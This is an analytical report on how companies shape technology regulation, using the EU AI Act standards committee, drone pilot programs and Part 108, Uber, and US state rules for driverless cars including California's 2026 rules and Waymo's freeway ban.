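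### Who sits on the AI Act committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who claimed to take part, or whom others described as taking part, and found 143. It published this count in January 2025:

| Who the person represents | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
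| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others. The Observatory adds the first two rows and concludes that corporate interests hold 55 percent of the seats. It argues that consultants may be speaking for clients they do not have to name.

The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the Observatory's count missed at least a quarter of them. The Observatory also could not confirm everyone it found. Its sample may include too many consultants, because they have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, though the Observatory sees no reason to think the sample is biased.

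The Commission has given two different answers about whether industry participants are in the majority. In early 2025 it told the Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and described this as a functional feature of technical work. Its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. By that count, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The reply doesn't give a response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The two counts may also classify people differently, since a consultant who works alone could be a "consultancy" in one and an "independent" in the other. Companies and their consultants probably make up about half of the committee, but neither count is good enough to show whether they are a majority.

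The Observatory's figures are weaker evidence for its more specific claim, that Big Tech dominates the committee. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies. Nearly a quarter came from American ones, which is about 13 people, the same number as civil society had. The Observatory's better evidence is that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Microsoft also co-hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024. A delegation leader has to present the position that the national committee agreed, but can influence the discussion that produces it. Over half the members of the French, British and Dutch national committees came from industry, and 2 of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

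EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They can join the debates but not vote. The EU pays them small sums to attend. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, gets about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, including those on AI. Even so, Small Business Standards chairs the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

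The Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude all companies that provide AI systems, along with their expertise.

### The dispute over the quality standard

Outsiders usually find it hard to tell whether companies got the standard they wanted, because they don't know what the companies wanted. JTC 21's work on quality management is an exception, because ISO and IEC had already published a candidate text, the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who worked on both JTC 21 and the ISO/IEC committee told the Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the AI Act.

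The companies had several advantages. CEN and CENELEC have agreements that favour international standards where these meet European needs, and CENELEC had taken 81 percent of its standards directly from IEC. People who work on both the international and European committees say large companies play a bigger part in the international one. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also edited the matching European project.

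They still did not get the international standard adopted unchanged. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the system. JTC 21 instead went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest.

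The result was EN 18286, the first European standard written for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. ANEC had contributed from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records. Companies that follow it can now presume they meet the parts of the Act it covers, chiefly the duty to run a quality management system.

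This case is strong evidence that a committee seat doesn't give a company control, since even the editor's seat was not enough. The companies lost mainly because their preferred text did not match the Act's existing definition of risk, and because the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that didn't match it. The Commission has less basis for rejecting a draft where the Act is vaguer, as it is on how much risk is acceptable. Companies may also have kept much of what they wanted in EN 18286. In late 2024, JTC 21 rated more than a third of its planned standards as highly or very highly similar to international ones in its own progress chart, and six of the seven international standards with a named editor had one from a company.

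### Missed deadlines and later dates

The Commission first asked for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. CEN and CENELEC fell behind, and their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures they agreed on. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and any comments would wait for the next edition.

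CEN and CENELEC promised that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry. But under these measures, fewer people write the drafts, and opponents have one less stage at which to stop a text. The first edition also becomes more important, because even a good objection may not change it.

The late standards then contributed to a change in the law. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending regulation came into force that moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for the change, along with late preparations by national authorities.

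Companies already selling high-risk systems therefore got another 16 months without most of the new duties, whether or not they had got anything they wanted from the committee. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected big technology companies of deliberately delaying the work to keep standard-setting at the international level. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 did delay the start of the quality standard by more than a year. But that standard was the first to be ready, so the dispute can't explain why the others were even later.

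Adam Leon Smith's newsletter on AI standards offers more ordinary explanations for the delay. The committee was large and diverse, and some requirements had no established technical practice behind them. The committee's diversity may therefore have protected the public from a weak standard while delaying any standard at all. Not every company gained from the delay. Small companies rely on standards to learn what the law requires, so the Observatory expected the delays to leave them with more uncertainty.

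The extra time did not satisfy critics of the Act. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic. The main duties remain, so companies that wanted lighter ones have so far won only a delay.

In late 2026, outsiders still could not trace a clause from a company's first contribution to the final standard. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents private, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged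 the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

The Commission had meanwhile proposed changes to the whole standard-setting system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the plan would cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four and make it easier for smaller firms to take part. It would also clarify when the Commission can use its own specifications if a standard is late, which would make delay less useful to a company that wanted no standard. But the plan would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies, and companies that had already written one would have a head start.

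## Do pilot programs and early operation set the terms of later law?

Companies can also influence a rule by running their technology before the rule exists, with or without permission. A pilot program grants permission on a limited scale and on special terms, partly so that the regulator can learn. By the time the regulator drafts a permanent rule, the companies in the pilot may be the only ones with experience operating in public.

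A pilot can shape the permanent rule in three ways. The companies running it supply the data, so the regulator knows most about the risks they chose to measure. Their design can become the model for the requirements. If a city tries out delivery robots that weigh 40 kilograms, a permanent limit of 45 will look reasonable, and it will exclude a rival's 60-kilogram robot. Their customers can also become a constituency against restrictions, because they would lose a service they already use.

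All of this can also work against the company, because a crash during the pilot also produces data, and neighbours who hate the noise can organise as easily as customers can.

### What sandboxes do for the companies in them

The most careful measurements come from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the regulatory sandbox, in which selected firms test products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox. Their probability of raising capital rose by 50 percent, and they were more likely to survive and to patent.

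The study uses firms' different entry dates to separate the effect of entering the sandbox from other trends. This only partly answers the objection that the regulator picks firms that would have done well anyway, because a firm may apply just when it is ready to approach investors.

Other firms may benefit too. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same sandbox and found benefits that reached beyond the participants. It also counted sandboxes in 57 countries. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* notes that about 50 countries had followed the UK while there was still little evidence that sandboxes helped firms raise money.

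These results measure what firms gain, not their influence over rules. A firm could raise millions without affecting anything the regulator later wrote, or go bankrupt after producing a test result that changed a rule. To measure influence, a researcher would have to compare later rules with what participants tested and what rejected applicants wanted to test. The funding results still matter indirectly, because a firm with more capital can pay for better comment letters.

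### From drone pilots to a proposed rule

With drones, we can trace the path from a pilot program to a draft rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, issued its main rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, in 2016. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under this rule most companies need an individual waiver to fly a drone farther than its pilot can see. Parcel delivery and pipeline inspection make little commercial sense without such flights.

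The FAA ran an Integration Pilot Program from 2017 to 2020, according to its page on *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. A second program, BEYOND, followed from 2020 to 2025. State, local and tribal governments worked with private companies in both programs. In August 2026 the FAA announced a second phase of BEYOND with eight new government participants, as Daleo (2026) reports in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*. Some companies grew large in the meantime. Zipline, for example, had made more than a million deliveries on four continents by April 2024, some of them under FAA waivers and test programs, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*.

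In June 2021 an FAA advisory committee with more than 90 participants, including alternates and observers, began work on a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Its final report, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (FAA, 2022), makes 70 recommendations and includes the committee's draft of a new Part 108. The committee wrote that it had drawn on lessons from both pilot programs.

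Its safety case shows how much depends on who supplies the data. The committee's chairs wrote that the "many flights" so far had caused no deaths and only one serious injury. They did not say how many hours those flights had lasted, and a count of zero means little without the hours. The report puts the acceptable rate for general aviation, which is mostly private flying, at 0.96 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. A drone company with no fatal accidents at all would need about

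3 / (0.96 / 100,000) = 312,500 hours

before it could say with 95 percent confidence that its own rate was lower. The 3 is there because a company that expects three accidents has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

One of the committee's subgroups used an estimate from DJI, the Chinese drone maker, that small drones flew more than 10.3 million hours in the United States in 2019. The subgroup calculated that this much flying would have caused about 99 fatal accidents at general aviation's rate. But the comparison favors drones, because most of the risk in ordinary flying falls on the people in the aircraft, and a drone has nobody on board. DJI's estimate also covered small drones in general, most of which the rules kept within sight of their pilots. The full committee chose a fairer benchmark, counting only deaths in mid-air collisions and deaths on the ground. The subgroup nevertheless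 thought that "Industry must advise the FAA as to what data to use".

### What the participants asked for and what they got

In 2024, Congress ordered the FAA to write the rule, and the agency published its proposed Part 108 on 7 August 2025. The table compares the committee's requests with the proposal, as summarised in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* and, for right of way, in Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

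| Issue | Committee's request, 2022 | FAA's proposal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position | Give way to drones below 400 feet | Give way in some circumstances, but not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas |
| Evidence that a drone is airworthy | Mainly the maker's declaration that it meets industry standards | Industry standards, with no traditional certificate |
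| Pilot qualifications | A new rating for flights beyond sight | No pilot certificate for the staff who oversee flights |
| Risk to people below | One acceptable level of risk, with doubts about using population density | Five categories based on population density |
| Permission to fly | Follow the rule, without waivers | FAA approval of each operating area |
| Outside data services that help keep aircraft apart | Optional | Operators use an FAA-approved provider or become one |

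The drone companies did best on right of way, which DroneXL (2026) calls the most contested provision in the proposal. Established users of low-altitude airspace lost out. AOPA, which represents private pilots, had refused to endorse the committee's report, partly because of this recommendation, and complained that the report published in March 2022 left out its dissent. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that balloon operators and crop-spraying groups also objected to the FAA's proposal. They worried that drones would be invisible to crewed aircraft, since the FAA would forbid drones to broadcast their position on the system those aircraft use.

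On other points, the proposal was bad for companies already flying drones. It would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, and it gives current waiver holders no clear way to move to the new system. Trade associations had wanted the FAA to recognise those operators' safety records. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone trade association AUVSI, welcomes the range of uses the proposal would allow but warns that it could disrupt experienced operators. Experts quoted in Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* see a substantial gap between the flights the FAA already approves and those the proposal would allow.

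DLA Piper reports that another group of operators told the FAA that approving every area separately "effectively becomes another waiver system". Smaller operators said the requirements suited large, well-funded companies better than those flying today. So the proposal may favour large companies rather than early ones.

DJI's experience is a good reason to doubt that supplying data leads to a favourable rule. The proposed rule would accept only drones made in the United States or in countries with a suitable airworthiness agreement, and no such agreement yet exists for drones. DJI, whose flight hours supported the industry's safety case, therefore could not sell drones for use under the new rule.

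Even where the proposal matches the committee's requests, the FAA may have been heading that way already. In 2021 it told committee members to consider highly automated drones whose operator "has no access to flight controls", so the proposal's emphasis on automation, which many operators dislike, was on the FAA's agenda before the committee met. Federal law had also directed agencies to prefer industry standards since 1996. The right-of-way change is better evidence of the committee's influence, because it departs from a basic rule of flying and the committee had set it out in detail three years earlier. But without an FAA draft from before the committee's report, nobody outside the agency can say what it would have proposed on its own.

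The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, refused to sign because the committee left out its requests for binding privacy rules and for public information about what operators do. The committee's membership helps to explain these omissions. Industry representatives led the committee and "dominated in numbers", the group wrote in a letter collected in the FAA's *Statement of Concurrence / Non-Concurrence* (2022). The group praised FAA staff for their openness, but found some discussions so technical that outsiders could not tell when a policy choice was at stake. The FAA's fact sheet on the 2025 proposal lists detailed duties on security and record-keeping, but none on privacy.

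Customers played a smaller part. A committee subgroup cited a 2021 Virginia Tech survey of a town that already had drone delivery. In the survey, 61 percent of respondents said they were likely to use the service and 17 percent raised noise as a concern. The foundation objected that the committee treated communities as people to educate and would not discuss whether communities should have any control over the drones above them.

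All of this concerns a proposed rule. The FAA missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 set by an executive order, and in January it reopened comments specifically on right of way and on the equipment that makes aircraft visible to one another. On 10 July it sent a final rule to the White House for review without publishing the text (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Ryan reports that the rule was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress. The committee had expected a long wait and asked the FAA to base waivers on the committee's recommendations in the meantime, which would have put them into practice before the public could comment.

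### Operating without permission

Some companies start operating in a legal grey area without waiting for a pilot program. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, describes businesses for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company grows until it is "too big to ban" and then asks its users to pressure politicians. Pollman and Barry think this works best for well-funded companies with mass appeal, and against state and local laws, especially when the company can fight in politics instead of in court.

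Uber is the best-known example of a company that began operating before governments wrote separate rules for it. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, followed it through American cities, state legislatures and courts. In their account, Uber first disregarded the taxi rules. Governments then wrote separate rules for ride-hailing but kept the taxi rules in force, so two sets of rules covered much the same service. California's utilities commission did this as early as 2013, when it created a new legal category for companies that connect passengers with drivers through an app.

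Collier and colleagues call the result "challenger capture", because Uber largely prevailed over the incumbent taxi industry. Customers and drivers had little organised power, and Uber mobilised large numbers of them to lobby for terms it could accept. Drivers gained less from this alliance than customers did. They took employment disputes to court but had not succeeded by the time of the study.

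"Capture" is a strong word for this. Uber's intent was clear, so the case passes the test of intent, which most accusations of capture fail. But Carpenter and Moss also require harm to the public interest, and many passengers preferred the new service to the taxis that the old rules protected. Whether the public lost depends on how one weighs cheaper and more convenient rides against drivers' pay and heavier traffic.

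The companies also lost some large fights. In Austin, Texas, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a ballot measure to replace a city rule requiring fingerprint checks on drivers. Voters rejected it in May 2016, and both companies stopped operating there. A year later the state legislature replaced local rules with a state law that did not require fingerprints, and the companies returned. They had less success in New York City, which in 2018 stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for drivers.

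Uber did worse in parts of Europe. Thelen's *Regulating Uber* compares its reception in the United States, Germany and Sweden, and finds that responses ranged from welcome to legal bans. The conflicts turned on different issues in each country, which drew in different groups. German courts banned UberPop, which used drivers without professional licences. In December 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the service was a form of transport, which left member states free to regulate it as transport. Uber used much the same tactics in all these places, so tactics alone cannot explain why it won in some and lost in others.

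Studies of companies that succeeded by breaking rules also tend to overstate how well the approach works, because political scientists rarely study companies that regulators shut down in their first month. Few technologies suit the approach. Uber could sign up thousands of voters in a city before officials reacted, but a drone company depends on one national regulator that can withdraw its waiver. A driverless-car company that needs a state permit has a similar reason to be careful.

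### The AI Act's sandboxes

The EU has written pilots into the AI Act. As passed in 2024, the Act required every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2026. Spain started early, and in April 2025 it chose 12 high-risk systems for a trial sandbox whose results were meant to inform guidance for other companies.

Companies that develop AI systems, or plan to, can apply if they meet the published criteria. Small firms and start-ups based in the EU get priority and normally pay nothing. Each participant agrees on a testing plan with the national authority. If it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act during the test. The company remains liable for any harm it causes others, and the authority can stop the test if it finds serious risks that nobody can reduce.

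This protection from fines mattered less in late 2026 than the Act's drafters had expected, because the amending regulation had postponed most duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Companies may still want the authority's advice, and they also receive an exit report that they can later use as evidence that a system complies.

Authorities can pass what they learn from a sandbox directly to rule-makers. Each year, national authorities must report on good practice, incidents and lessons learnt to the EU's AI Office and the board of member states' representatives. Where relevant, they must also recommend changes to the Act. The Commission and the board can read the exit reports, but the public can read one only if both the company and the authority agree. The public may therefore see a recommendation to relax a duty without seeing the test behind it.

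Small firms' priority access to sandboxes should at least keep the largest companies from supplying all the evidence. But a company that already sells a system to thousands of employers can still give its own records to EU officials without joining a sandbox.

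## Who shaped the state rules for driverless cars?

American states have written most of the binding rules on where and how driverless cars may operate. The federal government regulates vehicles, through NHTSA's safety standards, while states license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic laws. Driverless cars don't fit this division well, because their software is part of the vehicle and also does the driving. A state rule that requires a licensed person behind the wheel regulates drivers, but it also rules out any car built without a steering wheel. Companies that dislike a state's rule can take their cars to another state, or argue that the rule is a federal matter.

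California further divides the work between two agencies. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy the vehicles, while its Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for robotaxi companies (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

### Google asks for regulation

By early 2011 Google had quietly driven its prototypes more than 100,000 miles in California, with a safety driver in each car. According to the Associated Press's *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (2014), it worried that lawmakers reacting to a bad accident could set the technology back by years, so it asked for regulation first, starting in Nevada. It hired a local lobbyist and took the governor and other officials for rides. The bill passed 36 to 6 in one chamber and 20 to 1 in the other, too quickly for carmakers to influence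 it. Calo (2011), in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, knew of no earlier law that prohibited driverless cars, so Google may have mainly gained certainty that they were legal.

The law left the rules to Nevada's motor vehicle agency, whose staff had a few months to write them and did not know the technology. David Estrada, a Google lawyer, travelled to the agency's meetings. Bruce Breslow, who ran the agency, credited him with suggestions that made the rules far shorter and less onerous. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith said "it wasn't always clear who was leading" and described a drafting session at which Google, rather than the agency, answered the carmakers' suggestions.

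Officials rarely say so plainly that a company changed their rules. Breslow was already an enthusiast, so he might have kept the rules light without Google's help, but he says they would have been heavier. It is much less clear whether the public lost anything, because a shorter rule can be better and these rules covered only testing.

Google then took the same approach in California, where State Senator Alex Padilla sponsored a bill in 2012. Howard Posner, a legislative analyst, objected that the bill would let cars operate with nobody inside before the technology was ready. Padilla would not remove the provision, and Posner took this to mean that Google would not accept the change. Padilla said his office made the decisions. Carmakers were less successful than Google. They asked not to be liable when Google's equipment failed in one of their cars, but trial lawyers defeated the request.

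The governor signed the bill at Google's headquarters. It required the DMV to write rules for public use of driverless cars. In 2014, officials expected to allow that use by June 2015, but Google had to wait almost three years longer.

### Michigan's carmakers

Carmakers had more success in their home state. In 2016 Michigan's Senate passed bills that expressly authorised networks of driverless taxis, but only for motor vehicle manufacturers. Smith pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Michigan moves forward with autonomous vehicle testing* that General Motors could have run an authorised network while Google and Uber could not. General Motors and Ford had testified for the bills, according to the Detroit Regional Chamber's *Legislative Update* (2016), and no one on the committee opposed the bills.

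The original bills did not ban driverless taxis outside the scheme, but the companies running them would miss its benefits. Under the final law, these benefits included protection from local regulation and fees until at least the end of 2022, according to Miller Canfield's *Michigan's New Automated Vehicle Legislation*.

Uber objected to what it called "anti-tech protectionist elements" in Michigan's bills. Dykema's *Michigan's Governor Signs Historic Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2016) explains that before the bills became law in December, legislators opened the networks to companies such as Google, Lyft and Uber if they met certain conditions. One category of project, called SAVE, stayed reserved for vehicle manufacturers. State officials told Fortune (2016) that four carmakers, Google, Uber and Lyft had all helped shape the final text.

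The first version fits Stigler's theory of regulation. Established firms asked a friendly legislature for a rule that favoured them over newcomers, much as the railways had done with trucks. *Automated Vehicle Industry Activities in Michigan* (2017), by the Michigan Department of Transportation and the Center for Automotive Research, describes stimulating Michigan firms as a principal goal of the state's regulation. But General Motors was an early deployer as well as an incumbent, since it had bought the driverless-car company Cruise in 2016. Early deployers did not all have the same interest in who else could enter the market.

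Supporters introduced similar bills in at least six other states, according to Law360's *The SAVe Act* (2017), which condemns the bills as protectionist. In Michigan, the technology companies' opposition helped open the market. But the reported dispute was over who could run a driverless taxi, not how safe it had to be.

### California drops the licensed driver

California's DMV published its first draft rules for public use of driverless cars in December 2015. They would have made Google's plans illegal, because they required every car to have a licensed driver with a special certificate, ready to take over at any moment. The department wanted companies to gain more experience testing driverless cars before offering them to the public, according to its *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015).

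Google was "gravely disappointed", eWeek reported. According to Robohub's *California's new DMV regulations may kill the state's robocar lead* (2015), Google's own research had convinced it that handing control back to a person was dangerous, and it wanted cars that drove without one. In autumn 2016 the DMV exempted cars that need no human backup from the requirement. It revised the rules again after a formal comment period in 2017, and the final version took effect on 2 April 2018.

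| Issue | Earlier draft | Rules of April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the car | A licensed driver (2015) | Nobody, if the car needs no human backup |
| Proof of safety | The maker's certification and a driving test by an outside organisation (2015) | The maker's certification and a summary of its testing |
| Reports after public launch | Monthly, on performance, safety and use (2015) | No duty to send the DMV crash or disengagement reports |
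| Local say over driverless tests | An ordinance or resolution from local authorities (2016) | Written notice to local authorities |
| Liability in driverless tests | The maker certifies that it will pay when its technology is at fault (October 2017) | No such certification |

A disengagement is a moment when the automated system shuts off or a test driver takes over.

Every row shows a change in the direction a company would want. The DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) that it amended the rules after the 2017 comment period "largely due to comments". But not all the comments came from companies. Consumer and privacy advocates and local transport agencies also attended the 2017 hearing.

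The biggest change, to the licensed-driver requirement, came before that comment period, and at least two things besides Google's complaint could explain it. In September 2016, NHTSA published a national policy that the DMV had helped prepare. California DMV's *Invitation to Pre-Notice Public Discussions on Proposed Regulations* (2016) describes how the department then adopted the policy's division of duties between federal and state governments. The DMV had also said in 2015 that it would deal with cars without drivers in a later set of rules. Google may therefore have made the change happen sooner without causing it.

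California's DMV removed local authorities' say over driverless tests in two steps. By March 2017 it no longer required an ordinance, only that companies notify local authorities and coordinate tests with them. Commenters complained that "notify" and "coordinate" were ambiguous, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2017). The department then defined the notice in detail and deleted the duty to coordinate, although it could have defined that too.

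The 2017 revisions also added some duties, such as requiring a company to apply again before raising its driverless test cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Companies seemed content. Zoox, then a start-up, said the rules struck "the right balance", in a press report published by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. But the group's John Simpson complained later in 2018 that the department was "simply trusting Waymo", Google's former driverless-car project, without any real verification.

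Companies did not always get what they wanted from the California DMV. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules on driverless delivery vehicles it proposed in 2019 shows that it received 24 written comments and changed nothing of substance. The start-up AutoX wanted to charge for deliveries during tests, and the department refused. Cruise and General Motors wanted the text to say that their delivery partners could charge customers. The department did not add this, saying it was unnecessary because the rule already left companies free to form such partnerships.

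The opponents also failed to get what they asked for. The transport agencies of San Francisco and Los Angeles wanted vehicles to carry company markings and companies to record where their vehicles stopped at the kerb. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, wanted the department to reject the proposal.

### Arizona and Texas

A company that disliked California's rules could test in another state. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a testing permit. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Arizona relied on executive orders that imposed few requirements on companies, and by early 2018 Waymo was running cars there with nobody inside.

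On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her, but its backup driver was watching a video, according to a report on the Consumer Watchdog site. Eight days later the governor suspended Uber's testing but not other companies', and the state kept its light rules. California's new rules took effect as planned, 15 days after the crash. The death ended Uber's testing in Arizona but did not lead to the general crackdown that Google had feared in 2011.

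Texas went further than Arizona in limiting local control. A 2017 law let companies run vehicles without drivers if they met a few conditions, such as carrying insurance, and barred cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 the legislature passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. The state can now suspend a company that endangers the public. But it relies mostly on applicants' own declarations that their vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails.

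Company influence is hard to isolate in either state because officials in both wanted the investment. A state that competes for companies may write the rules those companies want before anyone lobbies it.

### Cruise, and the opposition from cities and unions

In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. The authority cited emergency calls about driverless cars that drove erratically or blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. The commission overruled the city that August and let Waymo and Cruise run paid services around the clock.

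Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV's response was mild because the 2018 rules gave it no penalty short of suspending or revoking a permit. It instead got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

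On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet. Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, after allegations that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in late 2024.

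Cruise had a rich parent company and had worked with regulators for years, but neither protected it from the DMV. Still, the DMV acted only after a serious injury and an apparent attempt to mislead it, and it had depended on Cruise for the video. By the Assembly's count, the DMV took action against only one other company between 2018 and the new rules of 2026. That was Pony.ai, a much smaller firm whose test car had hit a road divider and a traffic sign.

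San Francisco lost at the commission but later won in the legislature, which passed AB 1777 in 2024 in response to the city's public safety officials. The law requires companies to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds and lets officials order cars out of an area. Police can also send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, though the notice carries no specified penalty.

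Unions had mixed results. California's legislature passed Teamsters-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Even so, the DMV did not allow driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds on the state's roads until April 2026. In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City. Transport unions had opposed the plan, and it lacked support in the legislature.

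### California's new rules

In August 2024, the DMV issued a draft to replace its 2018 rules. It made a formal proposal in April 2025 and revised the text twice before adopting it on 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* attributes many of the changes to comments, several of them explicitly from the industry.

| Proposal of April 2025 | Final rule of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disengagement reports, with more detail | Reports only when a system failure makes a test driver take over |
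| A permit for each remote assistant, who advises a car but does not drive it | Training and record-keeping, but no individual permit |
| A list of all routes and local roads that heavy trucks will use | No list |
| A revised safety case within 10 business days of a material change | A description with an application or on request |
| Quarterly review of the plan for dealing with emergency crews | Yearly review |
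| An explanation of the causes of each hard-braking event | Data on the event, without the explanation |

A safety case is a company's documented argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough.

The table leaves out anything the DMV dropped between the 2024 draft and the formal proposal. Some of the changes improved the rule. A count of disengagements includes routine and precautionary ones, so it makes a company with cautious test drivers look worse than one that lets its cars take more risks. The DMV concluded that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety.

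Other concessions are harder to defend. The DMV often reasoned that it didn't need a routine report because it could request information about a particular incident, but it can only do that if it knows about the incident. Under the 2018 rules, it had learned of stalled cars from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and one dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes.

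Companies now have to report such stalls when someone must retrieve the car or drive it away. They must also send crash reports to the DMV after public launch, which the 2018 rules did not require. The department kept its ban on heavy trucks using roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on direct routes to places such as depots, although commenters had called the ban unworkable. It also asserted its right to have outside experts review a safety case. In the statement, the department defends that power at length and promises to protect trade secrets, which suggests that companies had objected.

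Some of the rule's content came from industry bodies. The DMV used an SAE International standard for its definitions of remote staff and for the failure measure that replaced disengagements. It took the main elements of a safety case from best practices set by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Companies also persuaded the DMV to leave vehicle design to NHTSA and to remove requirements that went beyond AB 1777. San Francisco officials had sought AB 1777 as protection, but it helped companies argue against stricter rules.

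The new mileage requirements should not keep out many rivals. A company with ordinary cars must drive 50,000 miles with a test driver before testing without one, or 5,000 miles each for ten cars. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles, but 400,000 of them can come from other states, so starting in a state with lighter rules can help a company qualify in California. Aurora, for example, has been testing self-driving trucks in Texas and told ABC7 News that it was encouraged by the new rules.

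### Waymo loses the freeways

The DMV's most important gain was the power to restrict a company without shutting it down. It can now limit how many cars a company runs, where and when they operate, how fast they go, or what weather they drive in. Waymo responded to the new rules by saying it appreciated the chance to help inform the state's approach, and just over six months later the DMV barred the company from California's freeways.

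Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Another appeared to try to get around a rolling roadblock by the highway patrol. The DMV, which had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It barred them from 11 November, for both testing and public rides.

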